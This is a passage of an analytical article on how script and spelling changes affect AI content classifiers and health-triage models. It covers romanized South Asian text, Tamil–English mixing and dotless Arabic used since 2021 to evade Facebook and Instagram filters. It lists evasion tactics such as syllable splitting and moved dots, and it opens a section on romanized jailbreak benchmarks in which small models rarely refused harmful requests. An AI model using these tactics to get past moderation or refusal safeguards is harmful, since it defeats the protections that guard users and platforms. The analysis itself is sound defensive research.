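A platform has to do something with each post. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, followed 3,017 posts to that point in June 2026. They trained a classifier on English hate speech and used its score s(x) to choose one of three actions:

- allow the post if s(x) < 0.031
- flag it if s(x) > 0.80
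- otherwise send it to a human reviewer

They chose the thresholds on 738 other English posts, looking for the fewest reviews that would still allow at most 5% of hateful posts and flag at most 10% of innocent ones. They then kept the thresholds fixed and ran the same test posts in English, in a mixture of Tamil and English, and in Tamil:

| | English | Tamil–English mix | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
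| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Innocent posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Posts whose action differs from the English version | – | 26.5% | 55.7% |

The system allowed fewer hateful posts in Tamil than in English, but it did so by sending many more Tamil posts to human reviewers. For every 1,000 posts, the reviewers would have to read 138 in English, 297 in the mixture and 637 in Tamil.

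A changed score doesn't reveal this by itself. A post whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.70 goes to review either way, while one that rises from 0.030 to 0.032 goes from being published at once to waiting for a reviewer. One harmless sentence, "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group", went from allowed to flagged when it became "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous". ("Oru" is Tamil for "a".)

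Following each post also shows who is affected. Here is what happened to posts after mixing, grouped by the action on their English versions:

| Post and action in English | Allowed after mixing | Reviewed after mixing | Flagged after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, allowed | 64.6% | 33.9% | 1.5% |
| Innocent, reviewed | 1.9% | 69.8% | 28.3% |
| Hateful, allowed | 8.6% | 79.3% | 12.1% |
| Hateful, flagged | 0.3% | 11.2% | 88.5% |

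The last row matters most for evasion. Of the hateful posts that the system flagged in English, mixing in Tamil got only 0.3% published automatically. Another 11.2% went to a reviewer, who might have let some through. Mixing languages would therefore be a poor way to evade this system, and most of the harm would fall on people who mix them out of habit.

A low rate of changed actions doesn't always mean that a system works well. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues ran the same procedure with HateBERT, another hate-speech model, without training it for the task. The system sent every post to review in both versions, so no actions changed.

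They also tried sending a post to review whenever its English and mixed versions led to different actions. This reduced the share of innocent mixed posts flagged from 10.4% to 4.6%, and the share of hateful ones allowed from 1.1% to 0.3%, while reviews rose from 29.7% to 35.5%. A real platform would first need a way to produce the English version.

The study doesn't isolate script any better than the Urdu one does. Its printed mixed examples use Latin letters, like the English originals, and the Tamil versions change the language. A program wrote the mixed posts, and the researchers inspected 500 pairs and discarded about a quarter of the initial candidates. Posts written by people may be messier than the ones that remained.

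### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of script-switching would keep the language and the words the same. This is possible in Serbian, whose Cyrillic and Latin letters correspond almost one to one, so a program can convert text between them without loss. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian to compare the internal features that sentences activate in Google's Gemma models. On average, the Cyrillic and Latin versions of a sentence shared 58% of the features active in either one. A sentence and its paraphrase in the same script shared about 54%, and unrelated sentences about 28%. Rewording changed the features slightly more than switching scripts did, which is another reason not to attribute the effects of translation to script. But Karne used only 30 sets of sentences and didn't test a classifier. Serbian is also common in both scripts, so models may handle it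 better than Roman Urdu.

Urdu has no such one-to-one conversion, so people have to check the converted text. Khan and Akter had GPT-5 draft the Roman versions, and three native speakers then corrected every sentence until it looked like something people would type. Even so, the salary sentence above uses "ikhrajat" for "expenses" in Nastaliq and "kharchon" in Roman. This difference hardly matters for judging a translation, but a single word may change a hate-speech classifier's output. The checkers in a script test should therefore allow natural spellings and reject synonyms.

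Three people can't supply the full range of spellings, so a larger group should do the typing. It would also help to start with some posts originally written in Nastaliq and others originally written in Roman Urdu, and convert each set into the other script. If all the Roman texts were conversions, a classifier's errors on them might come from the conversion rather than the script.

Next, new readers should see each post in one script only, explain what it means, and judge whether it is hateful. If they can't understand the Roman version, or don't find it hateful, a classifier that labels it as not hateful hasn't made an error. The researchers should report how many posts they drop at this stage, because dropping the hardest ones makes the test easier.

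The test also has to allow for a model giving different answers to the same text. Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina (2026), in *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'*, had native speakers write 375 questions about images in three Punjabi scripts: Gurmukhi, the Perso-Arabic Shahmukhi, and Latin. GPT-4o answered 90.9% correctly in Gurmukhi but only 78.1% correctly in all three. Singh and colleagues interpret the difference as knowledge that the model can use in some scripts but not others, but some of it could be chance. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering correctly each time would get all three right only 73% of the time, even if the script never changed. Running every text more than once in the same script would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

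For the script comparison itself, Singh and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the items whose results differ between two scripts. Suppose a classifier catches b hateful posts only in Nastaliq and c only in Roman Urdu. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

McNemar's test can check whether a classifier misses more hateful posts in Roman Urdu than in Nastaliq when each post is written in both scripts. Let b be the number of posts caught only in Nastaliq and c the number caught only in Roman Urdu. If script makes no difference on average, the test statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Suppose 140 of 1,000 hateful posts get different results in the two scripts. If b is 100 and c is 40, the statistic is 25.7, strong evidence that the classifier misses more in Roman Urdu. If both are 70, the statistic is zero, and a writer who always uses Latin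 letters gains nothing on average. But a writer who switches only after a filter blocks the Nastaliq version could still get 70 posts through. The results should therefore include b and c separately, along with the share of posts caught in Nastaliq that pass in Roman Urdu.

The researchers should do the same with innocent posts, using the same thresholds, to identify any classifier that, like Llama Guard 3, misses less harmful text only because it flags more text overall.

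## Romanized health messages and attempts to convert text back

The women who write to the Indian maternal health service on WhatsApp want their problems detected and aren't trying to evade a classifier. Khullar and colleagues tested whether language models could sort these messages by urgency, and the models did worse on messages in Latin letters. Converting those messages back into the usual script first worked fairly well, but a September 2026 study of Bangla dialects used fixed rules for the conversion and recovered almost nothing.

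### Sorting messages by urgency

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Medical experts drew up a list of emergency symptoms, and annotators used it to give each of 3,153 messages one of three labels:

- "Emergency" if the message describes, or could plausibly describe, a symptom that needs immediate care
- "Non-emergency" if it clearly doesn't, as with most questions about diet or sleep
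- "Insufficient Information" if it is too vague to tell, such as "I am a BP patient" (BP is blood pressure)

Annotators who independently labeled the same 200 messages agreed on 87.9% of those in native scripts and 87.1% of the romanized ones, so people don't seem to have found romanized messages harder to judge.

Eight language models then labeled the messages, with the symptom list in their instructions. Khullar and colleagues scored them by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels in proportion to how common each label is. The five strongest models scored 1 to 8 points lower on romanized messages, and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, scored nearly 7 points lower. These are the results for two of the strongest:

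| Language | GPT-4o, native script | GPT-4o, romanized | Qwen3-80B, native script | Qwen3-80B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |

Across all the models, Nepali showed the largest losses, up to 24 points. Latin letters are common in Nepali health questions elsewhere too. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* cites a reproductive health chatbot whose users wrote 61.0% of their queries in romanized Nepali and 23.2% in Devanagari.

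As in the Urdu datasets, the romanized and native-script messages are different messages, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of script. Khullar and colleagues therefore added a control. They took 453 prompts from OpenAI's HealthBench test set that physicians had already sorted into three levels of urgency. GPT-4o wrote each prompt in all six languages, in both the native script and Latin letters. The two versions had the same medical content, but five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanized one. This is good evidence that the way a message is written causes part of the loss. But GPT-4o may have chosen slightly different words for the two versions, and its spelling is probably tidier than that of people typing on their phones.

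### Which mistakes became more common

The table shows how four of the strongest models labeled the real messages, on average:

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Insufficient Information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
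| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient Information | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models caught almost as many emergencies in Latin letters as in native scripts. Most of the extra errors on romanized messages were "Insufficient Information" labels on messages that contained enough information. GPT-4o gave that label to a romanized Hindi question about what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy, but labeled a similar Marathi question in its native script "Non-emergency".

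Khullar and colleagues estimate that romanization could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors. They multiply the 41 million people the nonprofit has reached by the share of messages that are romanized (56%) and by the average loss in F1 (8.6%). This treats the loss in F1 as an error rate and assumes that everyone the nonprofit has reached would write in, so the estimate is very rough. Few of the extra errors would be missed emergencies.

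When a classifier misses a romanized message, the same error that lets someone post abuse without a "hateful" label can hurt a patient. A woman with a dangerous symptom may wait too long for help if her message isn't labeled "Emergency".

The outcome also depends on what the system does with messages the model can't classify. A health service can ask a follow-up question, but this delays help in an emergency. A platform that removes only clear violations would publish these messages. If it held back every unclear message instead, most of the delayed messages would come from people who romanize out of habit.

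### Two repairs for the health messages

Khullar and colleagues tried two repairs. GPT-4o either translated the romanized messages into English or converted them into their native script, and then GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B labeled the results. These are the weighted F1 scores:

| Messages given to the model | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanized | 75.9 | 70.5 |
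| Romanized, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanized, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Native script, translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |

For Qwen3-80B, translation closed 86% of the gap and conversion closed 97%. GPT-4o's gap was only 2.6 points, and both methods more than closed it. Conversion probably did better because translation can change the meaning. Translating the native-script messages into English lowered both models' scores.

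Two comparisons in the table help explain the gap. Once everything was in English, both models scored higher on the messages that had been romanized than on the others, so the romanized messages' content wasn't harder to classify. GPT-4o's score also rose by 4.2 points when it labeled its own conversions, so it must have been able to read much of the text it had mislabeled.

A third experiment shows a danger in converting everything. Khullar and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model to rewrite each message in clean native script, reason step by step, and then choose a label. They tried it on every message, and then only on messages that the model had first labeled "Insufficient Information". The results for romanized messages were:

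| Method | GPT-4o, weighted F1 | GPT-4o, emergencies caught | Qwen3-80B, weighted F1 | Qwen3-80B, emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct labeling | 75.9 | 64.3% | 70.5 | 63.9% |
| Rewriting every message | 77.7 | 51.7% | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Rewriting only the unclear ones | 82.5 | 69.3% | 76.4 | 71.5% |

Rewriting every message raised GPT-4o's overall score, but out of 1,000 romanized emergencies it would catch 517 instead of 643. Someone who judged a filter only by its average score could easily miss such a drop. The step-by-step reasoning could have caused it, though in an earlier trial of prompts on 500 messages, that reasoning had almost no effect on emergency detection.

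Rewriting only the unclear messages worked better and took less processing, since only 24% of messages went through the second step with GPT-4o and 16% with Qwen3-80B. But it doesn't help when the first label is definite and wrong. An emergency labeled "Non-emergency" is never rewritten, and neither would be an abusive post that a moderation filter labeled harmless.

### Fixed rules for converting Bangla

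In *5-DIALECTS-BN*, Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 sentences in five regional dialects of Bangla, each in both Bangla script and Latin letters. With plain instructions, all seven models they tested translated the romanized versions into English less well than the Bangla-script versions.

To find out why, they converted the romanized text back into Bangla script with fixed rules, which always replace the same Latin letters with the same Bangla ones. Only 2% to 14% of the results exactly matched the original, and 14% to 21% of the characters were wrong. The models then translated the converted text. The table gives their scores on chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

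| Model | Original Bangla script | Romanized | Converted back by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |

Conversion made the scores slightly worse. Jawad and colleagues conclude that romanization destroys information irreversibly, and that this explains most of the models' difficulty.

Romanization does merge some words. In a simplified scheme that *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* describes, पनि ("also") and पानी ("water") both become "pani". A fixed rule has to turn "pani" into the same Nepali word every time, so it will often be wrong. A reader can use the rest of the sentence:

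| Romanized Nepali | Meaning of "pani" | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| ek gilas pani | water | a glass of water |
| ma pani nepali hu | also | I'm Nepali too |
| ma pani khanchu | either one | I drink water, or I'll eat too |

Only the last sentence is truly ambiguous, and the surrounding conversation would usually make its meaning clear. In a sample of 1,233 Nepali sentences, spellings that stood for two or more words made up only 13.8% of the text. A larger sample would contain more of these ambiguous spellings, but a converter with a good dictionary could still restore most words without context.

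### Was the information really lost?

Both models translated the romanized text better before the rule-based conversion than after it. The rules' only input was that text, so the conversion must have damaged information it still contained. The test therefore doesn't show that romanization destroyed the information.

Another of Jawad and colleagues' tests also counts against their explanation. They romanized the sentences in several ways. One was Avro, the simplified scheme used in the main test, and another was ISO 15919, an international standard that uses accents to keep apart letters that Avro merges. If lost information were the main problem, the standard should have done much less harm:

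| Model | Bangla script | Avro | ISO 15919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2 | 43.2 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0 | 23.0 | 16.9 |

For GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, it did far more harm. A likelier explanation is that these models had rarely seen Bangla written with so many accents. Some of the study's other figures look odd, so I would not rely on their exact size. For example, after extra training, all four open models' scores on BLEU, another measure of translation quality, were exactly 12.0 points lower on romanized text.

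 Separate measurements rarely agree that closely.

People can also convert romanized text back quite accurately. For *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*, native speakers romanized Wikipedia sentences in 12 languages however they liked, and annotators then wrote them back in the native script. On average, only 5.4% of characters differed from the original, and some of those were acceptable alternative spellings. Wikipedia sentences are probably easier to restore than dialect, but informal romanization preserves most of the information for someone who knows the language.

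Software can use context in a similar way. One standard method, the noisy channel model, chooses the native-script sentence x that best explains the romanized sentence z:

x̂ = argmax P(z | x) · P(x)

P(z | x) is the probability that someone would spell x as z, and P(x) is the probability of x as a sentence in the language. For "pani", the first factor is about the same for both words, so the second one decides. The Dakshina paper compared this method with converters that treat each word separately. These are the shares of words each got wrong:

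| Language | Best word-by-word converter | With sentence context |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 32.5% | 18.6% |
| Hindi | 24.6% | 11.0% |
| Punjabi | 36.1% | 16.4% |
| Kannada | 21.0% | 17.1% |

Context roughly halved the errors in Hindi and Punjabi but helped much less in Kannada. Kirov, Johny and colleagues later used large pretrained language models to cut the average error across all 12 languages by another 3.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 18.6% (*Context-aware Transliteration of Romanized South Asian Languages*, 2024). That implies about one word in seven still came out wrong.

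Language models can also replace a word with a different one when they convert text, instead of spelling out its sound. *Beyond Specialization* (2025) describes rare cases in which GPT-4o converted the Marathi word "asieen" to आशियाई ("Asian"). A filter would then classify a word that the writer never used.

### Reversible alphabets and informal spelling

Text can change scripts without losing information if the conversion T is reversible, meaning that T(x) = T(y) only when x = y, so two different texts never end up the same. *Beyond Arabic* (2023) presents a reversible scheme that gives each of 198 Perso-Arabic characters its own Latin form and can convert the text back. Jawad and colleagues also convert Bangla into Devanagari and back for one model, using a mapping they describe as lossless.

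Accents don't always make a romanization reversible. *On Romanization for Model Transfer Between Scripts in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives a Chinese sentence meaning "She went to Lake Tahoe". Even with tone marks, its first word becomes "tā", which is also the romanization of "he", and the rest of the sentence doesn't show which is meant.

If text can be converted reversibly between two alphabets, a filter needs only a short set of conversion rules in front of its existing classifier. Ozaman's nearly reversible Kazakh conversion worked this way, without retraining or a new threshold. The approach depends on an official spelling, which romanized Hindi and Bangla lack.

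For informal romanization, the converter is a second model whose mistakes carry over to the classifier. It doesn't have to restore every letter, because the filter only has to produce the right label, and confusing "he" with "she" will rarely change the label. An operator could score both the original and the converted text and flag a message if either score is high enough, but this would require a stricter threshold, as it did when Ozaman combined two detectors. Training the classifier on romanized text, as in the Bangla guard experiments, avoids the conversion step.

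### Identifying the language first

Converting romanized text back to its usual script requires identifying the language. "Sampoorn" ("complete") should become संपूर्ण if the writer is using Hindi and سمپورن if the writer is using Urdu. The two languages are easy to tell apart when written in their usual scripts, but romanization removes that clue.

*CHALIS* tested four widely used language identifiers on text automatically converted to another script. All four were almost perfect on the original sentences. Three of them (FastText, OpenLID and GlotLID) got an F1 of 0 on every test of Cyrillic text converted to Latin letters. The fourth, GCLD3, scored 0.76 on Russian and 0.68 on Bulgarian but failed on Macedonian and Serbian, probably because its list of languages includes Latin-letter versions of only the first two. All four scored 0 on Kazakh in Arabic script.

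Homoglyphs hurt the identifiers much less. Most stayed above 0.9 on Czech and Slovak text with look-alike letters, though OpenLID fell to 0.54 on English. As with the Kazakh AI-text detectors, an ordinary change of script hurt performance more than a crafted attack did.

Identifiers built for romanized text do far better. *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan, 2023) presented the first one for Indian languages, which identified just over 80% of romanized sentences correctly. The best systems reached nearly 99% on native scripts. Benton and colleagues raised the romanized figure to 92.2% by training on varied spellings and some real web text. At that rate, 78 of every 1,000 romanized messages would still go to the wrong converter.

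Urdu remained the hardest of the 11 languages to identify in development tests. Training on varied spellings raised the share of Urdu sentences correctly identified from 42.8% to 64.6%. Confusing Urdu with Hindi may do little harm, because the two are so similar in everyday speech that a Hindi classifier could work on much of the converted text.

Mistaking a romanized language for English could matter more, because the filter would then skip the converter and the classifier would receive the message in Latin letters. Benton and colleagues' test doesn't measure this error, since it covers 20 South Asian languages and no English. Most of its sentences come from Wikipedia, while a live filter would also receive short, mixed messages such as "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye".

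## Dotless Arabic on social media since 2021

In May 2021, many Arabic speakers began leaving out the dots that distinguish Arabic letters so that moderation software would misread their posts. Palestinian families were facing eviction from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighborhood in East Jerusalem, and an 11-day war broke out in Gaza the same month. People who posted about these events reported that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were removing their posts or suspending their accounts.

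Dotless Arabic revives an early form of the script. Arabic for Nerds, a language-learning site, dates the first dots to the 7th century and says they spread gradually over the next two hundred years. Hyperallergic's *People Are Using an Ancient Method of Writing Arabic* reports that the Egyptian activist Muhammad Hamameh considered Morse code before he thought of dropping the dots, and that he described this in an article written without them.

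Few people had to learn the old script, because websites converted ordinary text for them. The National reports that one converter, Tajawz, had nearly a million visits within days of its launch on May 17. That shows large interest, though it doesn't measure how many people posted in the script. Al-Monitor's *How Egyptians are using an ancient Arabic script to evade censors* quotes a digital media lecturer in Cairo as saying that the style had caught on quickly, especially in Egypt.

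### How letters merge and how readers recover them

Arabic has 28 letters, but many share a shape and differ only in their dots. The letters for b, t, th, n and y, for example, look the same at the start or in the middle of a word once the dots are gone. The Arabic words for "grains" and "south" therefore become identical:

| With dots | Without dots | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| حبوب القهوة | حٮوٮ الڡهوه | coffee beans |
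| جنوب المدينة | حٮوٮ المدٮٮه | the south of the city |

The first word (on the right, since Arabic is read from right to left) is the same in both dotless phrases. Readers can tell which word is meant from the word that follows, much as Nepali readers can tell whether "pani" means "water" or "also". Without its dots, the Arabic word for "dot", *noqta*, could also mean "vigilance", according to Middle East Eye's *Facebook users deploy old Arabic font to bypass algorithm, support Palestinians*.

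*Character Iconicity vs. Arbitrariness* (Alomari, Ahmad and Al-shaibani, 2026) measured how much removing the dots merges words in Arabic Wikipedia. The number of distinct words fell by 24%, from about 1.75 million to 1.34 million.

Removing dots turns some letters into characters that modern Arabic doesn't use, such as the dotless b (U+066E). It turns others into ordinary letters, so شهر ("month") becomes سهر ("staying up late"), which is correctly spelled. A filter that looks for unusual characters could detect the first kind of change but not the second. A mixed-script check would miss both, because Unicode classes all these characters as Arabic.

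### Did it get past the filters?

Some Facebook users tested the style by sharing a picture of a violent slogan written without dots. Middle East Eye reports that the posts it had seen were still up at publication. But nobody posted the same picture with dots for comparison, and Facebook might have left that up too. The text was also inside an image, so software would have had to extract it before a text classifier could read it.

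The makers of Tajawz offered as evidence an example of converted text that Facebook's translation software mistranslated. A moderation filter is a separate system and might have done better or worse on the same text.

The best evidence comes from internal Facebook documents that former employee Frances Haugen gave to US regulators. *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press report published by Arab News, reports that, according to these documents, the dotless style had circumvented hate speech filters on Instagram. Facebook could see which posts its filters had missed, so its account deserves more weight than a user's guess about why a post stayed up.

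The Associated Press reports this finding in only one sentence and gives no number of posts or success rate. The finding shows that the style worked at least some of the time. The documents predate the May 2021 war, so some people must have been using dotless Arabic to evade Instagram's filters before it became popular, and Facebook already knew.

Outsiders couldn't easily measure how well dotless Arabic worked. For *Content moderation trends in the MENA region*, Aspen and Singh (2021) interviewed activists and journalists from the Middle East, who described workarounds as common. Aspen and Singh explain that platforms don't break down their published removal figures by language, so most of the evidence is anecdotal. Anecdotes probably exaggerate success, since a dotless post that stays up can spread as proof that the trick works, while few people notice one that disappears.

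### How the platforms explained the removals

Whether dropping the dots could help depends on why posts were disappearing. The platforms gave several reasons:

- An Instagram spokesperson blamed "a widespread global technical issue" for the removal of Sheikh Jarrah content, according to The New Arab's *Instagram says 'technical issue' caused removal of Sheikh Jarrah posts*.
- Instagram also said that an automated update had affected content that several users re-shared, and it and Twitter said that automated systems had suspended accounts in error, Fast Company reports.
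- Facebook, which owns Instagram, called some removals "enforcement errors". Its software had blocked hashtags about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem because it confused the mosque with a militant group, the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade.

A dotless hashtag could get past a filter that confuses two names, because the software would no longer find the name. But dropping the dots wouldn't avoid a fault that affects re-shared posts regardless of their text, and it wouldn't help much against mistakes by human moderators, who can still read the post. The internal documents describe many such mistakes, including one case in which moderators wrongly flagged a set of posts in Egyptian dialect 90% of the time.

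Rights groups disputed that these were isolated faults. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh recorded more than 500 violations between May 6 and 19, half of them on Instagram. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organization, complained that Facebook and Twitter had given the affected users no explanation. *Independent Study Should Be Crucial In Changing Meta's Policy*, a press release from the advocacy group Euro-Med Monitor, describes a later study of moderation at Meta (Facebook's new name). The study blamed a faulty algorithm and a shortage of staff who understood other languages and cultures.

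More recently, the activist news site Waging Nonviolence (2025) cited a report that found unusually low thresholds in the West Bank and Gaza, where Meta's software could remove a post with only 25% confidence that it broke the rules. A low threshold removes more innocent posts but makes evasion harder, because a disguise that lowers a post's score from 0.90 to 0.40 would get it past a threshold of 0.50 but not one of 0.25.

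### The 2021 test on an Arabic language model

Rom and Bar (2021), in *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*, noticed the trend and tested its effect on CAMeLBERT, a language model pretrained on standard, classical and dialectal Arabic. They used ordinary text to train it on two tasks, judging whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral and finding the names of people, places and organizations. A program then removed the dots from the test texts.

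They also tried three repairs, none of which required retraining the model:

- Removing the dots from every piece of text in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The model identifies each piece by a number, so a dotless word could get the same number as before. But 5,852 of the 30,000 pieces became identical to others.
- Keeping the original vocabulary and adding 17,280 dotless spellings, each with the same number as its dotted form.
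- Restoring the dots first, using a translation model that had learned from 10 million tweets and their dotless copies.

The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test text | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|
| With dots | 70.55 | 81.39 |
| Without dots, no repair | 44.86 | 9.16 |
| Without dots, vocabulary also without dots | 64.50 | 72.85 |
| Without dots, dotless spellings added | 65.03 | 71.68 |
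| Dots restored first | 68.27 | 67.97 |

Finding names probably suffered more than classifying sentiment because the model has to label each word separately, so it has little information to use when the name itself is unreadable. A tweet's sentiment can still be clear from the few words the model can read.

Restoring the dots recovered 91% of the loss on sentiment analysis. For recognizing names, changing the vocabulary worked better than restoring the dots. Rom and Bar suggest this is because the translation model sometimes inserts a word that doesn't fit, which does more damage when every word needs a label.

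The vocabulary repairs don't account for context, because a spelling can have only one number. If حٮوٮ is in the vocabulary as a whole word, the tokenizer always treats it as "grains" or always as "south", whatever the next word is. Adding dotless spellings could also cause errors in posts written with normal dots. If سهر ("staying up late") wasn't already in the vocabulary, it could get the number for "month".

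These results show that a common type of Arabic model performed poorly on dotless text in 2021, but not how a moderation filter would have handled it. Neither task involved hate speech, and a lower F1 can mean missed posts, false alarms or both. A filter could have flagged more posts after their dots were removed, as some of the Kazakh AI-text detectors did with text in Latin letters.

### Classifiers trained without dots

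In August 2026, Alomari and colleagues tested what happens when a classifier learns from dotless text in the first place. They trained small neural networks from scratch, some on ordinary Arabic and some on dotless Arabic, and tested each on the kind of text it had learned from:

| Task | Accuracy with dots | Accuracy without dots |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of book reviews | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| Topic of news articles | 97.1% | 97.3% |
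| Meter of classical poems | 96.0% | 94.6% |

Removing the dots made almost no difference to sentiment or topic classification. It did slightly more harm to the classification of poetic meter, which depends on the sounds of individual letters.

Alomari and colleagues then assigned the letters to the 19 dotless shapes at random, so that letters with nothing in common could share a shape. No human could read the result, yet classifiers trained on these scrambled alphabets classified sentiment and topic about as well. A classifier evidently doesn't need the traditional letter shapes, as long as its training text and the text it classifies use the same ones. The failure that Rom and Bar found therefore comes mostly from training on dotted text and then classifying dotless text. Kabir's team found the same with romanized Bangla.

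Alomari and colleagues also trained a network to put the dots back in Wikipedia text. It got about one word in 20 wrong (5.1%), compared with about one in seven for the software that restored romanized South Asian text. The languages and texts differ, but dots should be easier to restore because each dotless shape stands for only a few letters and there is no informal spelling to interpret.

Instead of restoring the dots, a filter could remove them from its training data and from every incoming post, so that the dotted and dotless versions of a post became identical. This is script canonicalization toward the form that carries less information. The operator would have to watch for innocent words that look the same as forbidden ones without dots. Alomari's results suggest that the filter would lose little accuracy overall, but the study didn't test hate speech.

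Some developers now train chatbots to cope with missing dots, though to handle misspellings rather than evasion. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on an Arabic language model, lists a missing dot among the ordinary misspellings that change a word's meaning. Its developers trained the model on altered questions so that it would answer what the user meant to ask. This training may not be enough for fully dotless text, because removing every dot changes a post much more than removing one.

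### What else Arab users tried on Facebook

Dropping dots is one of many ways Arab users have disguised pro-Palestinian posts. Hosny and Nasef (2025), in *Lexical algorithmic resistance*, studied these tactics using data scraped from Facebook, covering the period from the Sheikh Jarrah evictions to the war that began in October 2023. They examined which tactics were most frequent, which words people disguised most often, and where the users were, and found that tactics varied by region. Their short summary of the work, *What Happens When Your Voice Is Algorithmically Silenced?*, singles out splitting words into syllables and writing without dots.

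Counts from scraped posts can show which tactics people use, but not which ones work. Posts that Facebook has deleted can't be scraped, so a tactic that often fails will look rarer than it is. For *Who should set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) instead collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted. Comparing success rates would require recording posts as soon as they appear and checking later which ones are gone.

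People interviewed by The National described other tricks, such as moving the dots to the wrong place, mixing in Latin letters, changing the order of letters and adding an extra word to the end of each word. Palestinian users also learned to avoid the usual words for "martyr" and "prisoner". Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza, did this and put symbols or spaces between the letters of militant groups' names. Facebook still took down his page in 2020, and he had to start again for the 17th time. He also posted photographs of wounded protesters and of Hamas rulers' statements, so his disguised words may not have caused the ban.

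Such tactics aren't limited to posts about Palestinians. CDT (2024), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that speakers of North African Arabic dialects use "algospeak" (coded wording meant to get past moderation software) because they believe platforms censor them for political reasons.

### Between a habit and a crafted attack

Like a homoglyph attack, dotless Arabic is a deliberate choice, since hardly anyone writes a modern post without dots out of habit. It usually takes a converter or a special keyboard, so it requires a little more effort than habitual typing. Like romanized typing, it isn't tailored to a particular model, because the converter applies the same rules to every post and never queries the filter. Strictly speaking, it isn't a switch of script, since the letters are still Arabic.

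Because dot removal follows fixed rules, a platform can run the same kind of converter on its existing training data and produce as many labeled dotless examples as it wants, without collecting posts from evaders. Informal romanization is much harder to imitate because its spelling varies. Arabic for Nerds predicted in 2021 that it was "only a matter of time" before automated systems understood dotless text. Users who move dots around by hand, or drop only some of them, would be less predictable.

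Rom and Bar thought that most native speakers could still understand dotless Arabic, though they didn't test this. But Mona Elswah, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told The National that it was harder to read and write and "not a sustainable language". She saw it as a way to show platforms that users could fight back, not as a long-term solution. People who search for the normal spelling of a word may also miss dotless posts, which is a problem for activists who want a large audience.

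### Resisting wrongful removal, or breaking the rules

Hosny and Nasef see the evaders as defending their right to speak, and call the practice "digital micro-resistance". There is good evidence that many of the removals were wrong. Human Rights Watch found that Facebook had wrongfully suppressed Palestinian content in May 2021, including documentation of rights abuses (Arab News, *Facebook wrongfully suppressed Palestinians during May violence, says HRW*, 2021). According to Facebook's own documents, it had erred in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. The error rate for all removals may have been lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they think a removal is unfair.

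The mistakes also affected posts unrelated to the conflict. Aspen and Singh describe a Saudi dialect speaker whose post about a soccer match was removed, probably because the local word for "goal" roughly translates as "missile". Someone who drops the dots to get a post like that past a filter isn't trying to break any rule.

The same converter disguises a threat just as well. The slogan that users shared to test Facebook called for death to a country, and the internal documents mention the dotless style as a way around hate speech filters. Facebook was also missing a lot of harmful Arabic content. Iraq had the highest reported volume of hate speech in the region, yet hardly any of Facebook's reviewers knew the Iraqi dialect. During the war, the company set up a round-the-clock operations center, which it said would remove forbidden content faster and correct errors.

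We don't know what share of dotless posts broke the rules. Missing dots don't show whether a post is a violation, so flagging every dotless post would punish people who adopted the style because of the filter's earlier mistakes. Training the filter to read dotless text is fairer, but it only makes the filter treat both versions of a post alike, so a post that would be wrongly removed with dots would also be wrongly removed without them.

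## Whether language models refuse or misunderstand romanized requests

A dotless post only has to get past a filter, because people read it afterwards, but a romanized request to a chatbot works only if the model that should refuse it also understands it well enough to give a useful answer.

Two 2026 benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on romanization. In *Minionese*, three small models almost never refused harmful requests in several romanized languages. In *IndicJR*, romanization made attacks less successful in all twelve South Asian languages tested. Most of the conflict comes from how each benchmark defines a successful attack.

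### Refusal as a classification

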